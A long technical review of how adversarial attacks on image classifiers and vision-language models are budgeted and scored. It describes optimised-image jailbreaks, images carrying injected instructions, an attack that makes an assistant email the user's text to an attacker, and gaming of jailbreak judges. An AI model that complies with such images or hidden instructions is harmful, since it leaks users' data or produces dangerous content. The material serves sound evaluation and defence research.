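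Papers that propose defences now sometimes report this check. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) reports that unbounded attacks on its defence reach a 100% success rate, that the success rate rises with the perturbation budget, and that white-box attacks are stronger than black-box ones.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the defence has flattened the loss surface near the original picture, an attack might get stuck there but still succeed when allowed to move far enough. It would then reach 100% success with no bound while missing most of the adversarial images within 8/255 of the original. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item on their checklist, including this one.

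### A contest in which people replace the budget

The swapped photograph counts as a success only because the tester keeps the old label. If people label each submitted image afresh, the swap stops working, and the test no longer needs a bound to prevent it. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) designed a contest on this principle in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. An unrestricted adversarial example can be any distance from any photograph, but people must be able to say clearly what it shows. An unbounded attacker has more freedom than a contestant because he can submit static. In Gilmer and colleagues' scheme, the contestant resembles the spammer whose image must carry particular content.

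The task was to tell birds from bicycles. Brown and colleagues wanted two classes that people never confuse and that existing networks could separate perfectly on ordinary pictures, so that any errors would come from the attack. A classifier could output "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and it lost if it made a single confident mistake.

An image could count as an attack only if at least three people agreed that it definitely showed one of the two objects and definitely not the other. The object had to fill at least half of the image, with no part hidden or cut off. Paintings, toys and sculptures were not allowed, but photorealistic renderings were. Attackers received the full source code and weights of every defence. Because people had to review each image, a team could submit only ten a day.

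A classifier that always abstains would never make a mistake, so each defence first had to label at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures correctly and could abstain only on the rest. It could abstain on any number of attack images. Half of the prize money was for the first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days, and the other half was for attackers who broke defences.

Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up to their main contest with three fixed attacks. Two altered pixels without using the network's gradients, and the third rotated and shifted the picture. They expected people to beat these attacks with defences of no real value, and wrote one themselves to show how. It added a little random noise to the picture and replaced the network's probabilities with 1 for the winning class and 0 for the other. One of the pixel attacks follows the boundary between the classes, which the noise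 kept moving. The other estimates gradients from small changes in the output, but an output of exactly 0 or 1 hardly ever changes. The defence stopped both pixel attacks without eliminating any adversarial images. This is why the proposed rules for the main contest let attackers respond to each defence.

The design covers far more images than any bounded test, but the result is much coarser than robust accuracy. A single image is enough to break a defence, so a classifier with one odd weakness gets the same result as one that fails on everything. If a defence lasts 90 days, that shows only that the people who tried to break it in that time failed.

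Requiring judges to be unanimous also leaves a gap, because an image they disagree on doesn't count. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes a classifier with adversarial training for the same task. The altered pictures in its examples show obvious features of the other class, such as parts of a bird in a picture of a bicycle. Judges might well reject many of these as ambiguous, so the attacks that work against the best classifiers may be the hardest to judge.

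### What freely optimised pictures reveal

As the bird parts in those pictures suggest, an attack with a very large bound or no bound can also show what a classifier responds to. The tester can keep changing an image to raise the classifier's score for a class for as long as they like, then look at the result. Because the attack is certain to succeed, the tester learns only from the resulting image.

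In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) ran PGD from test photographs against ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers, with budgets far larger than those used in training. Against an ordinary classifier, the result looked like a noisy copy of the original. Against an adversarially trained one, it often looked like a real example of another class. They judged this by eye and gave no numbers.

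"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" explains the difference with a simple model of the data. One strong feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 95% of the time. There are also d weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted slightly towards the label, by η. One weak feature is almost useless on its own. But the average of all of them has a standard deviation of only 1/√d, so if η is 3/√d, a classifier that uses this average is right more than 99% of the time. With as many weak features as a 224 by 224 image has values, η is about 0.008. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.016 away from the label, the means favour the wrong label and the classifier is wrong more than 99% of the time.

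A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right just 95% of the time, but the attacker has to move that feature by at least 1 to fool it. On this data, any classifier with 99% accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

Ordinary training teaches a classifier to use both weak and strong features of an image. An attacker can exploit the weak features with thousands of tiny coordinated changes that look like noise, while changing a strong feature produces something recognizable, such as a wing or a wheel. Adversarial training makes the weak features unreliable, so an attacker has to draw something that people can see.

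In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this effect to generate pictures. For each class, they drew a random starting image with the same pixel averages and correlations as the photographs in that class, then raised the class score with 60 steps of PGD. On ImageNet, they bounded the attack at an L2 distance of 40, about 13 times the bound used in training. The largest possible distance at this image size is about 388. The pictures were recognisable, although the classifier labelled only 45% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly.

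They also scored the pictures, which allows a comparison with BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many classes. On ImageNet it can't exceed 1,000. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of a network's internal values on generated and real pictures, and a lower score is better.

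| Source of the ImageNet pictures | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Real training photographs | 331.9 | – |
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 |

The Inception Score ranks the robust classifier above BigGAN, but the FID ranks it well below. Santurkar and colleagues give a convincing reason for the difference. Their pictures are adversarial images, which often transfer to other classifiers, so the classifier behind the Inception Score is probably too confident about them. *An Introduction to Image Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) also points out that one perfect picture per class is enough for a perfect Inception Score. Someone who attacked the scoring classifier directly could therefore reach the maximum with 1,000 images that might look like static. The FID is the better guide here. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier has the lower Inception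 Score too, at 7.5 against BigGAN's 9.22.

Santurkar and colleagues give no score for an ordinary classifier, so the claim that only robust ones produce such pictures rests on looking at them. Whether it holds also depends on how the attacker searches. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used standard CLIP models with no adversarial training. When they optimised the pixels directly to match a caption, they got the usual noise. They then built the image as a sum of layers, from a single colour for the whole picture up to the full 224 by 224 grid, and optimised all the layers at once. They also shifted the picture at random by up to 56 pixels and added noise at every step. After 100 steps they had recognisable pictures of volcanoes, flags and city streets.

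| Classifier | Search | What the picture looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Tsipras and colleagues) | PGD on pixels, from a photograph | A noisy copy of the photograph |
| Robust (Tsipras and colleagues) | PGD on pixels, from a photograph | Often another class |
| Robust (Santurkar and colleagues) | PGD on pixels, from a random image | Recognisable, with an FID of 36.0 |
| Standard CLIP (Fort and Whitaker) | Direct search on pixels | Noise |
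| Standard CLIP (Fort and Whitaker) | Layers, shifts and added noise | Recognisable |

CLIP reduces the 150,528 values of an image to 512 numbers, so a vast number of images match any caption about equally well. Some of these images are recognizable pictures, but most are probably noise, and a plain search over pixels ends in noise. The noise that Tsipras and colleagues got from ordinary classifiers therefore shows that those classifiers classify many images that don't look like birds as birds, but it doesn't prove that they contain no information about how a bird looks.

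It is harder to say how much of the picture comes from the model and how much from the method. Layers favour large smooth shapes whatever the model has learned, and random shifts weaken any fine pattern that has to line up exactly. Fort and Whitaker measured only the balance of coarse and fine detail, which matches that of natural photographs. A random cloudy texture can have the same balance, and a method built on coarse layers would probably come close to it. Still, smoothness alone can't produce the cross of the Swiss flag, so the cross must come from CLIP. Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models were poor at generating images for no obvious reason.

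Images optimised without a bound can also reveal shortcuts that don't show up in an accuracy score. Fort and Whitaker had to steer the search away from text, because optimising against CLIP otherwise tended to produce images with the caption spelled out instead of depicted. Santurkar and colleagues used L-infinity adversarial training to build a classifier that tells horses from zebras, then tried to turn zebras into horses but failed, apparently because the classifier associated horses with blue sky.

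## Why an attack on generated output may need no budget

A classifier test with no budget tells us little because of how the tester defines success. Let y(x) be the true label of the starting image x, and f(x′) the label that the classifier gives the attacked image x′. The attack succeeds if

f(x′) ≠ y(x)

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. To test for one, the tester gives a vision-language model g the image x′ together with a text prompt p, and a judge J reads the reply. The attack succeeds if

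J(g(x′, p)) = harmful

Only the first condition includes the starting image x. Suppose the attacker again replaces a photograph of a horse with one of a ship. A good vision-language model describes the ship, and the judge finds nothing harmful in the description, so the attack fails.

| | Classifier test | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds if | The label differs from the starting image's true label | The judge finds the reply harmful |
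| What the tester must know about the starting image | Its true label | Nothing |
| A correct answer to a swapped photograph | Counts as an error | Counts as harmless |
| A perfect model with no budget | Fails every time | Never fails |

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain that researchers limited the norm of changes to the original image because "replacing a cat by a dog is not an interesting attack". They add that a jailbreak test doesn't need a budget to keep a label correct, because harmful text should never appear, whatever the input.

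Some tests of generated text still need a budget because their success condition refers back to the starting image. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) counts an attack on an unlabelled image as successful if the reply differs enough in meaning from the reply to the original image. Swapping a picture of a horse for one of a ship would easily pass that test, so the paper sets an L-infinity limit.

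Whether a reply is harmful can also depend on the picture. If an attacker submits a photograph of a threatening letter and asks the model to transcribe it, a judge who sees only the reply reads a threat, but someone preparing a police report might need that transcript. The second condition works best for content that would be harmful in any context, such as working instructions for a weapon. Even then, as Rando and colleagues note, an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent.

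A model that refuses every request would pass any jailbreak test, so the tester also has to measure whether the model is still useful. The bird-and-bicycle contest did this by requiring a minimum accuracy on clean pictures, but general usefulness is harder to measure because people use these models for many tasks.

An unbounded attack on a classifier is guaranteed to be able to reach 100% success, so a lower rate shows that the search failed. Attacks on a vision-language model have no such guarantee, because there may be no image that produces the harmful reply. A success rate of 70% might therefore be due to a weak attack or to the model resisting some requests.

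### Other reasons for leaving out the budget

A budget limits how far an attack may change an original image, but a jailbreak may not start from one. *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024) considers conversations with and without an image. If there is none, the attacker adds one, which doesn't have to resemble anything. He may only perturb an image that is already there. In the case without an existing image, an image optimised on 25 harmful requests also worked on 300 others.

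Another common reason is that a user who attacks his own session has nobody to deceive. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) distinguish this malicious user from a malicious third party, who plants an input in someone else's session and may have to hide it. The malicious user can submit any input he likes, just as the thief with the stolen phone can hold anything up to the camera.

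The argument from stealth is correct, but it applies to fewer attackers than it seems to. A user who has a model's weights can fine-tune it until it stops refusing or, as Carlini and colleagues point out, use the base model from before the safety training, so he hardly needs an adversarial image. A user without the weights might need one, but the company that runs the model can inspect what he uploads. The argument is therefore strongest for a closed model whose owner doesn't check images.

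Carlini and colleagues rely mainly on a different reason. They want to know how a model behaves in the worst case, so they accept any valid input that produces the harmful output, whether or not a real attacker would use it. Some alignment researchers expect that a sufficiently advanced model could cause a catastrophe by failing once. A tester worried about this has no reason to try only images close to a photograph.

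No search can examine every image, so the result depends on how hard the tester looked. Rando and colleagues argue that unbounded attacks are hard to compare partly for this reason, and that research aimed at scientific understanding should use smaller, well-defined problems, such as jailbreaks with a prefix of fixed length. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) partly addresses the difficulty for text attacks by measuring the attacker's effort in arithmetic operations. This measure leaves out practical constraints such as memory and waiting time, but it gives testers a common unit. An attack with no distance budget is still limited by effort, so a report should state the effort budget.

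A budget can also hide failures. If the nearest image that produces a harmful reply is 20/255 from the photograph, a test at 8/255 will miss it. Removing the limit keeps every image the bounded attack could have found, though the search may be less effective at finding the harmful ones. *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models* (2024) found large differences in success between attacks that began from different images, and concluded that low loss alone does not reliably indicate success. A tester who wants to find failures should therefore run bounded and unbounded attacks from several starting images, and count the model as failing on a request if any run succeeds.

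The last reason is consistency with text. Researchers almost always let a text jailbreak use any wording, so a limit on image changes would hold images to a stricter rule than text. Earlier text attacks were more restricted. According to *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), they flipped a single character, changed a word's number or gender, or swapped words for synonyms. Readers can see any change to a text, so the attackers tried to preserve its meaning instead of making the change invisible.

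*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) reports that most automatic attacks on language models either had an automated source of right answers or made only small changes, on the assumption that the right answer would stay the same. Text attacks needed a limit on the size of the change when the score depended on the original's right answer. They dropped it when the score came to depend on harmful output, though many still limit length. The comparison with text therefore repeats the argument about the two success conditions and adds little evidence of its own.

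### What Carlini and colleagues found in 2023

Carlini and colleagues attacked three open vision-language models, LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and Mini GPT-4, the last in two versions with different safety training. They began each attack with an image of random pixels and an ordinary prompt from a public collection of conversations. They then used PGD on the image to make the model more likely to begin its reply with a short abusive phrase they had chosen.

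A phrase can contain several tokens. The loss adds up the negative logarithm of the probability of each one, computed as if the model had already written the ones before it:

L = −Σ log P(t(i) | x′, p, t(1), …, t(i−1))

If a three-token phrase has probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is about 1.02 and the model writes the whole phrase with probability 0.36. The attacker can compute both in one pass through the model without generating any text. Carlini and colleagues needed to control only the opening because they found that once a model starts with harmful text, it usually continues in the same way.

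Each attack had an "arbitrarily large" budget and stopped when it succeeded or after 500 steps. A program checked for success by searching the reply for the chosen phrase. The models always output the most likely next token, so the same image and prompt always gave the same reply.

The attack succeeded every time on every model. The table shows the average distance between the random starting image and the successful one. The last two columns convert that distance to a typical change per pixel value, in steps out of 255, for a 224 by 224 colour image. Each column assumes a different pixel scale.

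| Model | Success rate | Mean L2 distance | Change per value if pixels run from 0 to 1 | Change per value if pixels are normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Mini GPT-4 (Instruct) | 100% | 2.51 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Mini GPT-4 (RLHF) | 100% | 2.71 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 | 2.6 | 0.7 |

Both assumptions are needed because Carlini and colleagues never state the scale. In the main text they describe pixels drawn uniformly at random, but in the appendix they label the unoptimised image as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. That would fit pixels already normalised for the image encoder. CLIP's normalisation subtracts an average and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.27 on the 0 to 1 scale, so a distance of 1 in normalised units is about 0.27 on that scale.

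The step size of 0.2 can be read in two ways. If each step moved every value by 0.2, the first step would cover an L2 distance of about 78. But 0.2 is probably the L2 length of the whole step. In that case, 500 steps could cover a distance of at most 100, so the attack could not have reached every valid image even though it set no explicit budget.

Even without a budget, the attacks produced average L2 distances well below 12.2 under either assumption, and 12.2 is the greatest distance that an 8/255 budget permits at this image size. The attacks may still have exceeded 8/255, because a small L2 distance can include a large change to a few values. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 is a poor comparison because those images have one forty-ninth as many values. A budget of the same strength per value would be 3.5 for a 224 by 224 image.

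Carlini and colleagues see no inherent reason to keep the altered image close to the starting image, and they report the distance between the two only to show how easy the attack was. Their method didn't look for the smallest change that would work, so smaller ones may exist. But every attack started from noise, and a photograph might need a larger change. They call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the other models, although the average distances differ by a factor of only 3 to 4.5.

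If the normalised scale is the right one, the changes for LLaVA are smaller than the rounding from saving an image with whole-number pixel values. Some attacks of that size might stop working once the image is saved. A tester can check this by saving and reloading each image, then recording the model's reply to the reloaded version.

The 100% also has a narrow meaning. The attack made the models write a short phrase the attacker chose, and the judge looked for that phrase. Carlini and colleagues give only a few examples of a model complying with a request for dangerous advice, and they describe the advice as poor, probably because the models weren't competent enough to give better.

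Text attacks on similar models did far worse. Carlini and colleagues tried two existing text attacks on Vicuna, the language model inside Mini GPT-4 and LLaVA. The attacks could change up to 30 tokens of a conversation, and the better one succeeded at most 8% of the time. This could have meant that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak.

To find out which, they built test cases with known solutions. They tried up to a million short token sequences on GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, until one made it produce a rare next word. They then asked each attack to find any sequence with the same effect. The better attack solved 11.1% of the cases, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Because the attacks missed most of the solutions known to exist, the low success rate on Vicuna was poor evidence of robustness. Test cases with known solutions can reveal that an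 attack on generated output is weak, as the guaranteed 100% does for attacks on classifiers, though less completely.

### Images that contain instructions

When an attack has no budget, the attacker can type a request on a white background instead of optimising pixels. *ImgTrojan* (2024), which studies a different attack, uses images of known jailbreak prompts on a blank canvas as one of its comparisons. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) encodes a request as a row of symbols and includes a key for decoding them. Under a rule that accepts any valid image, these count as successes alongside optimised static, although they are closer to prompts, while the static is closer to a classic adversarial image.

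Some successes of this kind are trivial. Rando and colleagues give the example of asking a model to repeat a harmful text, which reveals no new weakness. The visual version is to show the model a picture of the text and ask it to read it out.

Other successes reveal a real weakness, and comparing an attack with its text equivalent can show which kind a success is. The symbol code of Azulay and colleagues succeeded 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, against 10.7% for an equivalent code in text, so putting the code in an image added about 30 percentage points. Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically extend to images.

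A budget wouldn't stop an attacker from putting written instructions in an image. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) does this both with and without an L-infinity limit. In one test without a limit, a photograph of a tiger contains a sentence telling the model to say hello instead of describing the picture. The model is also asked separately what text it can see. Without this control, a model that can't read the sentence would look as safe as one that reads it and ignores it.

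It is better to report optimised images separately from images that contain written requests, because the two need different fixes. A developer can train a model to refuse written requests in images without making it any more resistant to optimised noise.

### Images that a filter could catch

An image optimised from noise still looks like noise, so a company could reject it before the model processes it. If it did, a high success rate on the model alone would overstate the danger to the company's service.

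A small budget doesn't solve this problem. An earlier experiment on classifiers found that simple detectors catch almost all images attacked at 8/255. An attacker who faces a filter has to submit an image that the filter accepts, which is a different requirement from staying close to a photograph. The tester can enforce the filter's requirement directly by running the filter as part of the attack and keeping only images that pass.

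Tests of a defence can mislead if they leave out attackers who prepare for it. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) blocked their own adversarial images by adding noise to them and cleaning them up with an image generator, but they don't know whether this would stop an attacker who prepared for it. There is reason to doubt that it would, because Athalye and colleagues weakened classifier defences with attacks tailored to them.

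### What would have happened without the attack

A harmful reply may not be caused by the optimised image. The model might have complied with the text request anyway, or any image might have weakened its refusals. The tester can check by sending the same requests with no image and with an unoptimised image.

| Comparison | What a similar success rate would mean |
|---|---|
| The request as text, with no image | The model complies anyway |
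| The request with a blank image | Adding any image may be enough |
| The request with unoptimised noise or an ordinary photograph | The optimisation added nothing |
| The words in the image, typed as text | Putting the words in an image added nothing |

These rates can be high. In the test by Qi and colleagues, Mini GPT-4 complied with 50.1% of the requests about violence and crime when it was given an ordinary picture and no attack. An attack with a 55% success rate on those requests would have raised compliance by only 4.9 percentage points.

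The experiment by Carlini and colleagues is less exposed to this problem, because a model given an ordinary prompt would almost never open its reply with one particular abusive phrase. Their appendix also shows a few replies to unoptimised noise alongside replies to the attacked image. When asked for a nasty letter to a neighbour, the models wrote a polite complaint if given the noise and abuse if given the attacked image.

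A test works best when it compares the replies request by request, as *VisInject* (2026) does by judging each reply against the model's reply to the same prompt with the clean image. Suppose a model complies with 50 of 100 requests without an attack and with 60 under attack. Only the paired results show whether the attack turned ten refusals into compliance and changed nothing else, or turned 30 refusals into compliance while disrupting the model so much that it could not answer 20 requests it would otherwise have complied with.

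The attack and the baseline also need the same number of attempts at each request. If the attack gets 20 and the baseline gets only one, some of the difference between them comes from luck.

### What the judge counts as harmful

In a classifier test, the budget keeps the score valid by ensuring that the original label is still correct. A jailbreak test without a budget relies on the judge to keep the score valid, so the judge's errors directly affect the result.

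Word lists make obvious mistakes. In the text experiments of Carlini and colleagues, Vicuna once output the target phrase followed by a statement that it was joking and had been trained to be polite, and the program counted this as a success. The researchers found fewer than ten such cases among the replies they inspected, and noted that testers would need better definitions once attacks succeeded more often.

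Most testers now use a language model or a specially trained classifier as the judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares both with human majority votes on 596 replies. It reports precision, the share of replies flagged by the judge that people also found harmful, and recall, the share of harmful replies that the judge flagged. The trained classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general language models had precisions from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

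The two numbers determine how far a reported success rate is from the true one:

reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

If an attack actually succeeds on 40% of requests and each judge performs as it did in that comparison, the measured success rate would be 47% with the trained classifier, around 30% with the language model that had the highest recall, and about 3% with the one that had the lowest. The success rates in two papers could therefore differ this much for the same set of replies.

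*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This removes the false alarms and brings the classifier's 47% down to 39%, close to the truth. It doesn't correct for missed successes, so the 3%, which was already too low, falls to 2.4%. A tester should therefore measure recall as well as precision, and measure both on replies from the attack being tested, because precision changes with the share of harmful replies in the sample.

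A judge's false positives become a bigger problem when the attacker can try many times. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, the chance that it flags at least one of 100 harmless replies is 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines this problem using more than 6,000 human labels of replies that four language models gave to text prompts. One attack it examines makes small random changes to each request and samples up to 10,000 replies. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correcting for the judge's precision.

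*A Coin Flip for Safety* concludes that judges do only slightly better than chance on attacked models. However, people labelled only replies that an automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so accuracy over all replies would be higher. The finding that success rates are inflated is less affected, since those rates count only flagged replies. Agreement between several judges was not a reliable sign that they were right.

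In the same experiments, human ratings of harm stayed roughly level as the attacks continued to optimise. An attacker who optimises against the judge may produce harmless text that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. Like swapping the horse for a ship, this exploits the scoring rule, and a limit on the image would not prevent it. The tester can reduce the risk by scoring the final replies with a judge that the attack never used and having people check a sample.

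People also have to agree on what counts as a successful attack. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* marked a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* instead scores how much useful information the reply gives, and finds that earlier scoring methods greatly overstate success compared with human judgement. One cause is that jailbreaks that bypass a model's safety training tend to make it less capable. The first definition suits a test of whether safety training stops the model from trying to comply, and the second suits a test of how much an attacker gains.

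### Tests of erased concepts in image generators

The argument about success conditions also applies to image output. A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt, and its developers may want to stop it from producing certain kinds of picture, such as those in the style of a living artist. Concept erasure does this by changing the trained model.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a common score. The tester gives the altered model g′ a list of N prompts, and a classifier f checks each picture for the erased concept c. The score is the share of pictures that still contain it:

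(number of prompts p with f(g′(p)) = c) / N

A lower score is better. The formula does not compare the prompt with an original prompt, so the tester may use any wording, including strings that mean nothing to a person. If such a string brings the concept back, the model was still able to draw it.

*M-ErasureBench* (2025) shows why ordinary prompts aren't enough to test concept erasure. The original model, used as the baseline, draws the concept almost every time. All the erasure methods tested on text prompts greatly reduce that rate when the prompts are ordinary. When the prompts are optimised to bring the concept back, it appears much more often for two of the methods, and for one of them it appears in about two thirds of the pictures. The rate hardly changes for a third method, which its developers trained against such prompts.

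*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) proposes two explanations of what erasure does. It may make the model less likely to generate the concept at all, or it may only interfere with how the prompt guides the image inside the model. In the second case, the model could still be able to generate the concept, and an attacker would only need another way to elicit it. The paper therefore combines adversarial prompts with other kinds of tests, and examines what the model generates in place of the concept.

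The objections to unbudgeted jailbreak tests also apply here, in a slightly different form. The classifier determines whether a picture counts as showing the concept, so an attack optimised against it could produce a picture that it labels as the concept but that people would not recognise as such. A model that draws a grey square for every prompt would get a perfect score, so testers also measure the quality of its other pictures and how well they match their prompts. Lu and colleagues find that methods that resist adversarial prompts tend to have more side effects on the model's other pictures.

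## How vision-language models respond as the budget grows

A larger budget can't improve a model's true worst case, but the attack's measured success rate can still fall, because a tester sees only the images that the attack finds. In experiments that run one attack at several budgets, the measured rate sometimes rises with the budget and sometimes falls.

### Mini GPT-4 at three budgets and without one

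Qi and colleagues looked for a single image that would weaken MiniGPT-4's refusals on any request. They collected 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity, and optimized the image with PGD for 5,000 steps to make the model more likely to write these sentences. The bounded attacks started from a photograph of a panda, and the unbounded attack started from random noise.

They compare the method to prompt tuning, in which a developer optimises an input instead of retraining the model. An image that makes the 66 sentences likely may also make the model comply with other harmful requests. To test this, they paired each finished image with 40 requests not used in the attack, sampled ten replies to each, and judged the replies by hand.

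| Image | Abuse of a group | Disinformation | Violence or crime | Hostility to humanity ("X-risk") | All 40 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% | 40% |
| 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 67% |
| 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% | 78% |
| 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% | 79% |
| No budget | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% | 82% |

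The percentages are consistent with 13, 9, 15 and 3 requests in the four categories, and the last column weights the categories by those numbers. Over all 40 requests, compliance rises each time the budget grows, but most of the rise comes by 16/255. The attack at that budget adds 27 percentage points, compared with 42 for the unbounded attack.

By category, abuse and disinformation rise with each increase in the budget, while violence and X-risk peak at 32/255. X-risk then drops by 20 points at 64/255.

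### Why a larger budget can score lower

The runs at 32/255 and 64/255 started from the same panda image, so an attacker with the larger budget could also submit the image found at 32/255. The worst case for X-risk at 64/255 is therefore at least about 73%, and the 53.3% describes only the image that the 64/255 run found. Carrying the best result forward slightly overstates the worst case when the figures are noisy, but a fresh sample of replies would correct this.

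The drop could be due to chance. X-risk has only three requests, so each figure rests on 30 replies, and the fall from 73.3% to 53.3% is a difference of six replies. If all the replies were independent, two equally effective images would differ by that much about one time in ten. Replies to the same request tend to have the same outcome, which makes such gaps more common. The drop for violence is nine replies out of 150, which could easily be chance too.

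The attack's objective also differed from what the test measured. A larger budget guarantees only that the lowest possible loss on the 66 sentences doesn't rise, and an image can make those sentences more likely without making the model more likely to answer a request about a crime. PGD may also have missed better images at the larger budget, as in the cases of hardness inversion on classifiers.

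Qi and colleagues ran a second test that helps separate these explanations. They used 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. They scored the replies for six kinds of toxicity with two automatic judges, Perspective API and Detoxify, and repeated the whole test three times. Every score from both judges rises when the budget grows from 16/255 to 32/255, and rises again at 64/255. The dips between bounded attacks disappear with this larger amount of data, which makes chance a good explanation for them. However, continuing a text is a different task from answering a request.

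Toxicity didn't rise further with the unbounded image. Perspective API flagged at least one kind of toxicity in 66.0% of the replies to it, compared with 67.2% at 64/255. Severe toxicity fell from 12.2% to 8.0%. Repeated runs varied by only about half a point, so random sampling of the replies can't explain that drop.

Starting from noise, a weaker search, or the mismatch between the sentences and the test might explain this result. These data don't separate the explanations, because only the run without a budget started from noise. An unbounded attack starting from the panda image would isolate the effect of the starting image. The final loss on the 66 sentences would show whether the search failed, since a successful search would reach at least as low a loss without a budget as with one. The repeats also reused the same images, so they don't show how much a second image made at the same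 budget would differ from the first.

### Four goals for an attack on LLaVA

The budget an attacker needs also depends on what he wants the model to do. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, imagined an assistant that reads web pages and sends emails for its user. They attacked a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, a language model with more safety training than Vicuna, and tried to make it do four things:

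- answer every question with one fixed sentence that sends the user to a website
- copy the user's text into a command that would email it to the attacker
- comply with harmful requests
- answer as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome

Bailey and colleagues optimised each image for the fixed-sentence and leaked-text attacks on 52,000 ordinary instructions and tested it on 1,000 others. The fixed-sentence attack succeeded only if the output matched the sentence exactly, and the leaked-text attack only if the output was a valid command containing the user's text. For the jailbreak, they optimised the image on harmful requests paired with replies that begin by agreeing, then judged the answers to 100 new requests by hand.

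The Eiffel Tower attack needed a different method because a large set of suitable false answers would be hard to write. The researchers gave LLaVA a written instruction to treat the tower as being in Rome and recorded the probability of each next token. They then optimised images to make LLaVA produce the same probabilities without the instruction, and tested them on 20 questions whose answers depend on where the tower is. The best images changed LLaVA's answers about facts not included in the instruction, such as which river runs beside the tower.

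They also rounded the finished images to whole-number pixel values, so their results don't depend on changes too small to survive saving the image. Some of the 2023 results from Carlini and colleagues may have depended on such changes.

| Limit | Fixed sentence | Leaked text | Jailbreak | Eiffel Tower in Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
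| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| 64/255 | not run | not run | not run | 70% |
| No budget | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |

A tester who used only a budget of 8/255 would conclude that an image can almost always make the model output the fixed sentence but can almost never make it say the Eiffel Tower is somewhere else. Without a budget, the Eiffel Tower attack works on 17 of the 20 questions. A test whose budget suits one goal can miss most of the failures for another, even in the same model.

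The leaked-text attack does worse at 8/255 than at 4/255. With 1,000 test instructions, the seven-point gap is too large to be due to chance. If both runs started from the same picture, the image found at 4/255 was also allowed at 8/255, so the search at 8/255 failed to find an image that would have done better.

The jailbreak's success rate falls much further, from 92% at 16/255 to 64% without a budget. After examining the failures, Bailey and colleagues suspect that the image overfitted. The attack optimized the image to make the model begin by agreeing, and with enough freedom to change the image, it found ones that produced the agreement but no answer. They consider the unbounded version the most relevant one for jailbreaks, since the user controls the whole image. But the 64% is the most misleading figure here, because an unbounded attacker could also use the image from 16/255.

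Text attacks also show that more freedom doesn't guarantee more success. Bailey and colleagues optimised 32 tokens of text with no restriction on wording. The text worked on 82% of the jailbreak requests, less often than the images at 8/255 but more often than the unbounded image. In the test by Qi and colleagues, 32 unrestricted tokens took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack, yet compliance with requests about violence or crime fell to 24.0%, half the rate with an ordinary picture. They note that 32 tokens allow only about 10^128 combinations, far fewer than the images available at any of their budgets, but warn that better methods for searching text could narrow the gap.

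### Patches of unlimited strength

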